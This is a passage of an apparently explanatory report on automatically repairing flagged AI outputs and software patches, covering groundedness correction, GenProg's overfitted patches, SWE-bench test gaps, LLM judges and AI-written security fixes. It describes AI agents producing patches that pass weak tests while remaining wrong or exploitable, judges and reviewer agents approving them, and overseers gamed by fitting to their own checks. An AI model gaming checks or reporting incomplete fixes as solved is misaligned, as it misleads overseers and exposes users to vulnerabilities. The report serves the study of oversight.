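None of the 31 attempts led to a different unsafe tool call. Verma and colleagues contrast this with the 12.4% of failed text repairs that got worse, and suggest that revising a plan is safer than rewriting content. The comparison is uneven because the 12.4% leaves out successful repairs. The rate for all 426 answers was 4.9%, and if revisions went wrong at that rate, 31 attempts would produce no bad outcome about one time in five.

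The best guardrail also varied by model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, checking the text alone reduced unsafe actions to 2.4%, compared with 6.8% for checking the tool calls. When Claude refused in words, it usually made no tool call either. The other three models did not show this pattern. In system administration, 16.5% of runs ended in an unsafe action even with both checking and revision, so an overseer there needs more than a repair loop.

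### Microsoft's correction of unsupported claims

Microsoft's groundedness correction, the feature that changed Kevin to Jane, is a commercial example of rewriting. In Microsoft's announcement, *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, katelynrothney (2024) explained that customers who could already detect unsupported claims had asked what they could do besides block them. The post argues that filtering can leave text incoherent, and that worries about invented claims had held back the use of AI in fields such as medicine.

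A developer supplies source documents and turns the feature on. When the service finds a sentence that the documents don't support, it uses a language model to compare the sentence with the documents. If the sentence is unrelated to them, the service may delete it. If they partly overlap, the model rewrites the sentence to match the documents. This happens before the user sees the original. An early version of Microsoft's developer guide, *Quickstart*, shows the service returning the unsupported passages to the developer's software, so the developer can learn of the problem, but the user learns of it only if the developer passes the information on.

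Researchers at Microsoft had earlier described a similar design in *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023), though the product may work differently. In their design, one program finds unsupported sentences and another rewrites them. The detector checks whether the source supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither, and flags it in the last two cases. It therefore flags true statements that the source doesn't mention. The rewriter "strictly trusts and follows" the detector and does no checking of its own. This lets it focus on producing fluent text, but a false alarm can lead it to replace a correct sentence with a fluent but incorrect one.

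Microsoft still labels correction a preview more than two years after announcing it. The company advertises the feature on its product page, but the standard guardrail settings in Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, list only "annotate" and "annotate and block" as actions for a detected risk. Groundedness detection is also a preview in those settings, and it works for models but not yet for agents.

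Critics questioned Microsoft's correction feature as soon as it appeared. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, told Euronews that it would probably reduce invented claims but could not eliminate them. Dhar added that Microsoft had not said how large the reduction was, and that measuring it would take a lot of data on known errors. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* raised the concern that using AI to correct AI could create a false sense of safety. It also reported that, in the best cases in early data, only 0.1–1% of the targeted inconsistencies remained after correction.

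According to The Decoder, Microsoft responded that the tool improves consistency with the source documents but does not guarantee accuracy. That is a fair description, but it leaves the developer responsible for the sources and for what the rewriter does with them. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the generator answers 5%. The source reads, "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%" and drops the date. If the rate had risen to 5% since July, the service replaced a correct answer with a wrong one that matched the source's figure.

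## Why software patches that pass their tests are often wrong

When Microsoft's service changed 5% to 4.5%, nobody could tell from the text alone whether the repair was correct. Software repairs are easier to study because anyone can run the repaired program on new inputs. For more than a decade, researchers have done this to measure how often automatic repairs pass their tests but are still wrong.

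Much of this work concerns a method called generate-and-validate. It needs a faulty program and a suite of tests, at least one of which fails because of the fault. The repair system then goes through four steps:

1. It runs the tests and notes which lines of code the failing tests use. These lines are the suspects.
2. It changes a suspect line, for example by deleting it or by inserting a line copied from elsewhere in the program.
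3. It runs the tests on the changed program.
4. If every test passes, it keeps the change. If not, it tries another, until it succeeds or runs out of time.

The system uses the failing tests to identify what to fix and the passing tests to avoid breaking the rest of the program. The same test suite therefore both detects the bug and checks the fix. An overseer does much the same if it edits a flagged answer until its own classifier stops flagging it.

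### GenProg's 55 repairs

GenProg, an early generate-and-validate system for repairing C programs, creates a population of random patches, scores each by the tests it passes, and combines and alters the better ones. In 2012 its developers tried it on 105 defects in large programs and reported that it fixed 55. RSRepair and AE are similar systems. RSRepair's developers reported that it fixed all 24 defects they tried, and AE's developers reported that it fixed 54 of the 105 defects GenProg was tried on.

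Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reapplied the patches and compared the programs' outputs with the correct ones. GenProg had produced 414 patches, often several for one defect. Of these, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one of the tests they had supposedly passed. The other 110 were plausible, meaning they gave the correct output on every test, and covered 18 defects. Qi and colleagues examined each plausible patch and found that 5 were correct, covering 2 of the 105 defects.

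The 304 bad patches passed because the tests were weak proxies, meaning that they checked something easier than whether the output was right. For 73 of the 78 tests of libtiff, an image software package, the script checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops, where 0 means it ended normally. A patched program could produce the wrong image and still pass. GenProg accepted 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them failed once somebody checked the output.

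GenProg tested its patches to PHP, a programming language, with a script that was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched copy. A patch could therefore make the script stop early and return 0, the code for success, even though a test had failed. GenProg also ignored the part of the exit code that records a crash, so a crash could count as a pass. An AI overseer has a similar weakness if the text it is judging can influence its verdict, for instance through hidden instructions.

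### Repair by deletion

Even the plausible patches were mostly useless. Of the 110, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, because they either removed a statement or block of code or inserted a return or exit command so that the code after it never ran. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made every test pass. Some patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs such as decompressing files.

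Patches could easily remove safety checks in this way. One libtiff defect was a badly written check for integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space set aside for it. The check sometimes reported an overflow when there was none, and one test exposed this. No test required the check to detect a real overflow, so the patches deleted it. This brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run their own code.

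To find out how much GenProg's elaborate search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early.

| System | Defects attempted | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
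| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the other repair systems. It produced three correct patches, so deleting code is sometimes the right fix. For two of those defects, the developers' own fix also deleted an "if" statement.

Qi and colleagues think Kali's wrong patches are useful to programmers, though they don't recommend Kali for fixing bugs. Many of the patches change the same line or function that the developers later changed, so they show a programmer where to look. The patches only help in this way if the programmer knows that they are clues and that the bug is still there.

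People who read the patches may not notice that they are wrong. In an earlier study, programmers did maintenance tasks on code with GenProg's patches, and were as accurate as with human-written patches while needing less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that there is no sign that any of the programmers thought the patches were incorrect. Code with a feature missing is probably easy to follow, and the study's questions were about maintaining the code, so the programmers had little reason to ask what it no longer did.

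### Stronger tests left GenProg with no patches

Better tests eliminated GenProg's wrong patches but did not lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty scripts and, for every plausible but wrong patch, added a test that exposed the error. They then reran GenProg on each defect for which it had produced a wrong patch. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added a test for each of those two defects, GenProg found no patches.

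There are two possible explanations for GenProg's wrong patches. It may have been unable to write the correct ones, since it can only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the program. A later system called SPR could in principle write correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have written only 3 of those patches. GenProg's scoring also gave it little guidance. Most of the defects had just one failing test, so a partly correct patch that still failed that test scored no higher than the unpatched program.

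Better tests therefore turned wrong repairs into rejections. For an overseer, that is an improvement, since a customer is usually better off with a stock message than with a false statement about her refund. But better tests didn't produce more correct repairs. Wu and colleagues describe a similar result for Opad, a tool that looks for crashes and memory errors. Opad rejected 321 of 427 known overfitted patches, but adding it to SPR yielded only one more correctly repaired bug.

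Extra tests can also preserve the fault. If a tool generates them by recording what the faulty program does, some will pass only if the faulty behaviour remains. Wu and colleagues report that one system with generated tests introduced fewer new faults in 16 of 19 relevant cases. On incomplete fixes, it did better in two cases and worse in two.

Repair systems did better when they had better information. Prophet, which learned from a large collection of successful human patches, correctly fixed 14 of the 105 defects. ClearView, which patches programs while they run, learns rules that hold during normal runs, such as limits on a value, and enforces a rule when an attack breaks it. In a test with ten security holes in the Firefox browser, its patches stopped attacks on nine. Qi and colleagues judged at least four of the nine patches correct, even though ClearView was meant only to keep the program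 running.

These results are old, and the set of defects was imperfect. GenProg's developers had chosen it, and 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what a program did. Unlike GenProg, language models can read bug reports and write new logic.

### A second set of tests

Tests that weren't used to guide a repair might reveal mistakes that the guiding tests can't. Smith, Barr and colleagues built an experiment around this idea in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six assignments in an introductory programming course. The instructor could solve each assignment in 13 to 24 lines.

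Smith and colleagues tested two repair systems, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (later renamed RSRepair), on assignments that each had two test suites. The instructor wrote one suite from the task description, and a tool generated most of the other from the structure of a model solution. The researchers let each system use one suite and judged its patches with the other.

In the main experiment, the systems had to produce patches that passed all of the instructor's tests. The median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests. For programs that already passed most of their tests before the repair, the systems were at least as likely to break working behaviour as to fix anything. This matters for AI overseers because many of the outputs they flag are mostly good, as in Verma and colleagues' experiment.

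One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program failed only when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. This time GenProg used the generated test suite, and one of its patches made the program usually return the third number if the second was smaller than the first. Only one test in that suite, 2, 0, 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number.

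| Input | Correct median | Student's program | After GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (used for the repair) | 1 | no answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The last three rows come from the instructor's suite. The patch fixed one of those cases and broke two. Another GenProg run, with different random choices, produced a patch that makes the program return the third number only after ruling out the other two. This patch gives the right answer for any three numbers. (Smith and colleagues call its checks for equal numbers incorrect, but if two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median.) Both patches passed the suite GenProg was using, so GenProg had no basis for selecting the second over the first.

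Larger test suites reduced overfitting. The source of the tests also mattered, since patches built with the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches built with the generated tests did on the instructor's. Stripping unnecessary changes out of GenProg's patches did not help, so a small edit is not necessarily safe. Having several patches vote on each answer helped very little.

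Novice student programmers overfitted too. They could submit their work as often as they liked before the deadline, and each time they learned how many of the instructor's tests it passed but not what the tests were. Their final versions often failed generated tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the repair systems. An employee who rewords a reply until the guardrail accepts it may make the same kind of mistake. However, the experiment involved only beginners and very short programs, so it is weak evidence of how experienced programmers would do.

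### Language models and real bug reports

Most research on repair by language models uses SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and must write a patch. SWE-bench then runs tests from the developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that software engineers screened for quality.

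Unlike GenProg, the models tested on SWE-bench don't have access to the tests while writing a patch, so they can't fit the patch to them unless the answer was in their training data. When a wrong patch passes, the usual cause is therefore a gap in the tests, not overfitting. An overseer that tells the generator what it checks for removes this protection against overfitting.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches, written by three coding tools, that had passed SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that a project's developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something else.

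They then used a language model to write tests that would pass with the developers' patch and fail with the tool's, or the reverse. They found such a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the problem description did not say what the program should do.

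From this, Wu and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong. As they note, the estimate depends on the 77 being typical of the 260. They also counted none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong. If all 51 were wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

One undecided case involved an error when saving a figure in a certain format in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The tool's patch removed the figure's connection to the drawing surface before saving and left that connection empty on reloading, which is a common solution. The developers' patch kept the drawing surface available after reloading. The bug report didn't specify either behavior. A shop's overseer faces a similar gap when the shop's written policy doesn't specify how much a reply should tell a customer.

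Some of the errors resemble GenProg's. In sympy, a mathematics library, a check for imaginary coordinates raised an error for ordinary points when a setting called `evaluate` was off. The developers corrected the check, but one of the tools made the program skip it whenever `evaluate` was off. This stopped the false errors but also let the program accept points with imaginary coordinates.

The language models more often changed too much than too little. Of the 77 patches, 21 differed from the developers' patch because they added a change in behaviour, and only 4 because they left one out. Extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches. One patch fixed its bug but also repeated a line of code, so a list ended up with duplicate entries. Reviewers of AI repairs should therefore closely check any change that does not address the flagged problem.

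*SWE-ABS* (2026) goes further in strengthening the tests. It distinguishes code that the tests never run from code that they run but don't check closely enough. To find the second kind, it creates deliberately wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. Wu and colleagues report that the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%.

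This figure is higher than Wang and colleagues' 11%, but it comes from different patches, and some of the rejected patches may be correct. Before its main evaluation, *SWE-ABS* found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required something specific to the developers' patch. Those tests were revised or removed, but similar ones may remain.

Two other results depend less on estimates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites work in which added tests exposed 345 patches, spread over 36 tasks, that SWE-bench had wrongly counted as passing. Wu and colleagues report that correcting the software that reads the test results, without changing any test, altered the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified. Qi and colleagues had found the same kind of error ten years earlier in GenProg's scripts, which misread exit codes.

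### What maintainers would merge

The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to merge, want a patch to be readable and follow the project's conventions as well as pass the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes), 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each pull request.

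The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted is reported at 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would not be merged. Other reviewers disagree about patches too. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

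It would be a mistake to read METR's result as "half of the passing patches are wrong". The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- The patch did not properly fix the problem.
- It broke other code.
- Its code was poor, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's standards.

Only the first two mean that the program misbehaves. How common they were relative to poor code varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not fix the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them, and maintainers objected only to the quality of the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

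For a shop, the equivalent of poor code might be a clumsy but accurate email, which does far less harm than a fluent one with the wrong amount. In software, poor writing and errors are less clearly separate, because other people have to change the code later and may introduce faults if they misunderstand it. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The scores were still about half of those based on tests alone.

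METR stresses that the models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. It does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. This is a fair caveat about what the models can do, but a single attempt is still the relevant test when an overseer releases a repair as soon as it passes a check, because the generator gets no comments from a maintainer in that case either.

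The reviews were also somewhat artificial. Maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, and METR told them not to reject patches for lacking new tests, which favoured the AI. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

### When the tests reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

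In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One task was to make a diagram tool show the types that programmers had written into their code. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A model could solve the problem and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the task description left out. In one case, sympy's developers had fixed three faults in one function at the same time. The description mentioned only one, but the tests checked all three, so models often fixed only that one and failed.

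OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. METR found fewer wrongful rejections. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and they thought the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one. The two findings are compatible because most failed patches are wrong, but tasks that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to be flawed.

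Tests that are too strict can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the developers had added this parameter in a particular version of the software, a change it had evidently learned about in training. An overseer that compares repairs with a reference answer could similarly favour whatever resembles that answer over other correct answers.

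OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that they let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers named weak tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the tasks, while a separate review that relied more on AI gave 4.1%.

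### Newer benchmarks and AI judges

Some newer benchmarks try to measure directly what METR's maintainers judged, which is whether they would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what they would be willing to merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of criteria, including whether the patch works, whether it breaks anything and whether it follows the project's conventions.

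This kind of grading takes a lot of expert time for each task, and an overseer handling thousands of outputs a day can't wait for it. Agents can write their own tests, and *SWEPatchTest* (2026) examines how well such tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones. Alternatively, a language model can judge each patch.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested three such judges, a Google Gemini model and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, on patches from agents that solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The judges accepted a larger share of successful patches from stronger agents, but the share of failed patches they accepted rose faster. After an adjustment for differences between tasks, they accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

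The likely reason is that a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct work. If so, a company that upgrades its generator but keeps the same judge may release a larger share of the faulty repairs the judge checks, even as the total number of faults falls.

However, faulty tests could explain part of the result. Patches counted as failed if they failed the SWE-bench tests, which sometimes reject correct work, and more of a stronger agent's failed patches are probably correct. The judges also accepted failed patches more often on problems that few other agents had solved. Those problems may be hard to judge, but OpenAI also found many faulty tests among them. Maintainers would have to review the disputed patches to determine whether the judges or the tests were wrong.

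## Security fixes written by language models

Ordinary software tests check that a program works when people use it as intended. A security vulnerability usually causes trouble only when an attacker sends an input that no ordinary user would send, and test suites contain few such inputs. A patch can therefore pass every test and still leave the vulnerability in place.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python program that built a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) from outside text and ran it, so an attacker could insert a command of their own into the text. An AI agent assigned to fix this added a check on the text's length and renamed some variables, but kept the call that ran the command. An attacker could therefore still insert a command if it was short enough. The patch passed the tests because they used only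 harmless text, which still produced the right output.

An overseer that repairs security faults needs a check that includes hostile inputs, and one hostile input is often not enough.

### What each kind of test can detect

Researchers judge security patches with several kinds of test:

- A proof-of-concept input is a known input that triggers the vulnerability, for example by crashing the program. If the patched program no longer crashes on it, the patch has stopped that particular attack.
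- A regression test checks that something the program could do before the patch still works.
- A developer's test is one that the project's own developers added when they fixed the bug. It typically tries inputs close to the one that caused the trouble and checks that the program handles them as the developers intended.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C/C++, Go and Rust. They gave an agent a description of each bug and instructions for building and testing the project. After the agent had edited the code, they rebuilt the program and ran the proof of concept ten times, because some crashes happen only occasionally. They then ran the regression tests and the developers' tests. They repeated the experiment with three of Anthropic's models, listed here from oldest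 to newest:

| Model | Stopped the known crash | Passed regression tests | Passed developers' tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 wrote 101 patches that stopped the crash, but 33 of them failed the developers' tests. Anyone who ran only the proof of concept and the regression tests would think that the model had nearly solved the problem.

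In Le and colleagues' results, the pass rate rose from the oldest model to the newest by 16.9 percentage points on the developers' tests and by 12.5 on the known crashes, although there was less room for improvement on the crashes. These figures don't really support their claim that models are improving much more slowly on the developers' tests. Most of the gain on those tests came with Opus 4.7, so later models may well have narrowed the gap further.

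### A patch that stops the crash and breaks a feature

One of the 112 bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which returns a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])`, with a decimal number at one end and an empty array at the other, crashed the program. PHP gives each type of data an internal number, and the function added the endpoints' type numbers to check whether both were text. For some combinations of types, the total was high enough that the function treated both endpoints as text when they weren't. The crash happened when PHP tried to read a non-text value as text.

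Le and colleagues compare two ways to fix this crash. PHP's developers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch keeps the addition but, just before PHP reads the text, raises an error if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing regression tests.

However, PHP's `range` function is supposed to accept a number at one end and a number written as text at the other. For example, `range(9.9, '0')` should convert the `'0'` and return a list of numbers. It does so with the developers' patch but raises an error with the defensive patch, which therefore fails a test the developers had added for this call.

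The defensive patch fails because it breaks a feature, and nothing in the example suggests that an attacker could still cause the crash. Failing a developer's test therefore doesn't prove that the vulnerability remains. The 33 failures from Opus 4.7 could include patches that left the vulnerability in place, patches that broke something else, and perhaps some good patches that the tests wrongly rejected, a problem OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified.

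Le and colleagues argue that a fix that blocks the proof-of-concept exploit but breaks part of a feature is worse than no fix, because it gives false assurance and hides the underlying vulnerability. That's a good argument when the vulnerability is still there. If the fix removes it, as seems to be the case here, many website owners would prefer an occasional error message to a crash that an attacker can trigger at will.

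### Showing the agent the attack

An overseer that returns a faulty output for repair must decide how much to reveal about the fault. Le and colleagues tested one version of this choice on the 62 bugs in Go, using Sonnet 4.0. In one condition, the agent received only a description of the bug. In the other, it also received the proof of concept, which for these bugs was a short, readable program that called the vulnerable function.

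When given the proof of concept, the agent stopped the crash in 59 cases instead of 43, but the number of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Le and colleagues ran each condition once, so the difference of 4 could easily be chance.

On the C/C++ bugs, access to the proof of concept made no difference to either result. The proof of concept was usually a raw file that a reader could learn little from, and the agent already had a crash report that pointed to the faulty code.

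This is the same kind of overfitting that GenProg showed. If an overseer explains a problem to the model by passing on its own check, the pass rate will probably rise faster than the quality of the repairs.

### Working programs that attackers can still exploit

Developers' tests mix security with other qualities. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, measured the two separately. One of Google's Gemini Flash models received the code and type of 64 vulnerabilities in Java programs and wrote five patches for each. It had to return the corrected code immediately, without running it. One patch was lost to a timeout, leaving 319. Al-Maamari then ran the patches through a test that attempts the attack and through each project's full test suite.

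| Result | Patches |
|---|---|
| Stopped the attack and passed the functional tests | 79 (24.8%) |
| Passed the functional tests but remained exploitable | 33 (10.3%) |
| Stopped the attack but failed a functional test | 1 (0.3%) |
| Failed on both counts | 164 (51.4%) |
| Did not compile | 42 (13.2%) |

The patches averaged 0.832 for functionality and 0.251 for security. These averages exaggerate the contrast. The functionality score is the share of tests a patch passes, so a patch that breaks two tests in a thousand scores 0.998. The security score is in practice all or nothing, since a patch that fails to stop the attack scores 0. Only 112 of the 319 patches (35%) met an all-or-nothing standard for functionality.

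Those 112 are the patches that an overseer with only ordinary tests would release, and 33 of them, or 29%, were still exploitable.

Results varied widely with the type of vulnerability. The model fixed 45% of infinite loops but had no success in 40 attempts at input validation, even though 95% of those patches compiled. A missing loop exit is often visible in the code, whereas validating input requires knowing which inputs are legitimate in that particular application. Permissions vulnerabilities had the highest share of patches that passed the functional tests but remained exploitable, at 35%. These categories are small, though. The model attempted each vulnerability five times, so the input validation results cover only eight vulnerabilities and the permissions results only four.

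Al-Maamari found almost no patches that came close to succeeding, and concludes that refining a failed patch is unlikely to help. The scores don't support this conclusion, because they don't measure how close a failed patch came. A patch that blocks most routes to the vulnerability but misses the one in the test scores 0 for security, the same as a patch that blocks none.

### What AI reviewers missed

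The shell-command patch was one of 170 results that Bai and colleagues call silent failures, meaning code that passes its functional checks but is insecure. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent systems and got 1,030 usable runs. Some tasks were to fix known vulnerabilities in real projects, and others were to write a secure version of insecure code. A security scanner and a scoring formula flagged 252 of the results that had passed the functional checks, and manual review confirmed 170 of them.

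All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is far weaker than current ones. The figure of 170 out of 1,030 is not a failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose later batches of tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures, and the scanner and formula may have missed others.

They sorted the failures into three types:

- Omission (82 cases): the agent left out a protection that the task required. In 42 of these, it kept a dangerous function call that was already in the code, as in the shell-command patch.
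- Introduction (52 cases): the agent added a vulnerability that wasn't there before. Ten of these had a password, key or similar secret written directly into the code.
- Inadequacy (36 cases): the agent added a defence that an attacker could get around.

Inadequate defences had the highest average exploitability score, though the scoring formula is rough. Bai and colleagues think an incomplete defence may be riskier in practice than a missing one, because a later reviewer may see it and assume the problem is solved.

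Four of the seven systems divide the work among AI agents with different roles, often including a reviewer. In one task, the program had to read files that a user asked for by name. The planner listed the steps but left out restricting the user to one folder. The engineer followed the plan and joined the user's text to the folder's path without checking that the resulting path stayed inside the folder. The reviewer approved the program after checking that it did everything it was supposed to do.

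A reviewer took part in most of the confirmed failures from these systems and rarely flagged the security problem. But if a reviewer caught a vulnerability and the engineer fixed it, that run would not appear among the failures. The study therefore shows that AI reviewers miss some vulnerabilities, but it cannot show what share they miss.

Some evidence suggests that the agents shared blind spots. On 26 of the tasks, at least three of the seven systems produced a failure involving the same type of vulnerability, and these account for 107 of the 170 cases. The systems shared a model and had nearly the same instructions, so either could be the reason. If the model is the main reason, asking a second copy of the generator to approve a repair gives less protection than it seems to.

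### Vulnerabilities that a repair adds

A patch may leave the original vulnerability open or introduce a new one, and each failure needs a different check. The proof of concept for the original vulnerability won't detect a new one in another part of the program.

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) counted only new vulnerabilities introduced by patches for the bugs in SWE-bench. They ran three security scanners on the files before and after each patch, and kept a finding only if at least two scanners reported new problems in the same file. One of the researchers then inspected the remaining findings and discarded false alarms.

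| Bugs | Source of the patches | New vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, about 21,000 | Llama 3.3 | 135 |
| Full set, about 21,000 | Human developers | 12 |
| Test set, 2,294 | Llama 3.3 | 9 |
| Test set, 2,294 | GPT-5.4 nano | 3 |
| Test set, 2,294 | Human developers | 2 |

On the full set, Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, added about eleven times as many vulnerabilities as the developers did. It did so when fixing only about 0.6% of the bugs, most of which were unrelated to security. The true numbers are probably higher for both the model and the developers, because the method discards any vulnerability that only one scanner finds.

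GPT-5.4 nano, a newer model, had 3 vulnerabilities, which is encouragingly close to the developers' 2. With so few cases, though, the study can't show whether the model is as safe as the developers or several times worse.

Llama wrote one of its patches in response to a request for better password hashing. Hashing scrambles passwords before the program stores them, so that a thief who copies the database can't just read the passwords. The project already used Argon2, a method designed to make guessing slow. Instead of upgrading it, Llama wrote a new version with SHA-256, which lets a thief test guesses much faster. It also added a password check that used MD5, which is older and even weaker. A user with the right password could presumably still log in, so an ordinary test would pass.

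Sajadi and colleagues also examined patches from four agent systems on the test set. Three added between 2 and 4 vulnerabilities each. The fourth, OpenHands, added 44, but 35 of these came from just three bugs. Its changes for one of those bugs totaled more than 500,000 lines. In general, new vulnerabilities were more common in patches that changed more files. An overseer could therefore limit the size of a repair, though a limit would not have helped with the length check in the shell-command patch.

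Security patches written by humans are also imperfect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, cites a finding that about 12% of security patches were defective. About 7% of patches did not fully fix the vulnerability, and 5% introduced a new one.

### Attacking the patch before accepting it

A fix by human developers in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, shows what testing against a single proof of concept can miss. If an archive contained a file named `../escape.txt`, the library would write it outside the folder the user had chosen, where it could do damage. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path starts with the path of the chosen folder, which stopped the reported attack.

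But the check only tested whether the file's path started with the same characters as the chosen folder's path. If the chosen folder was `/tmp/x/target`, an attacker could name a file so that it landed in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/`, and the check would allow it. The developers fixed this in 2025 by requiring a slash after the folder's name.

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, use this example to introduce a system that looks for such variants before it accepts a patch. It works in four steps:

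1. An attacking agent writes a working attack on the vulnerable program.
2. A patching agent edits the program until that attack fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different attack, through the same vulnerability, that works on the patched program.
4. If it finds one, the patching agent must block that as well. The search can go on for up to four rounds.

A separate program, rather than either agent, determines whether each agent has succeeded. It runs the attacks and restores any attack files that the patching agent has altered. If an attack can't run, for instance because the patched program no longer builds, the system doesn't count it as blocked.

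Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the system on 101 known vulnerabilities with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In 41 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had blocked the first attack. An overseer that tested each patch against only the first attack would have released all 41 patches.

They tested the final patches against a second set of attacks that neither agent had seen. They compared the results with those of a single attempt by the same model with no attacks to work from.

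| Attacks used for judging | Blocked after a single attempt | Blocked after the full process |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the official fix stops (101 vulnerabilities) | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Attacks that still work after the official fix (40 vulnerabilities) | 42.1% | 62.5% |

The two methods tied on 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities when tested against attacks that the official fix stops, so most patches got no benefit from the extra work. The average cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per vulnerability, which is trivial for a flaw in widely used software but not for an overseer that repairs thousands of outputs a day.

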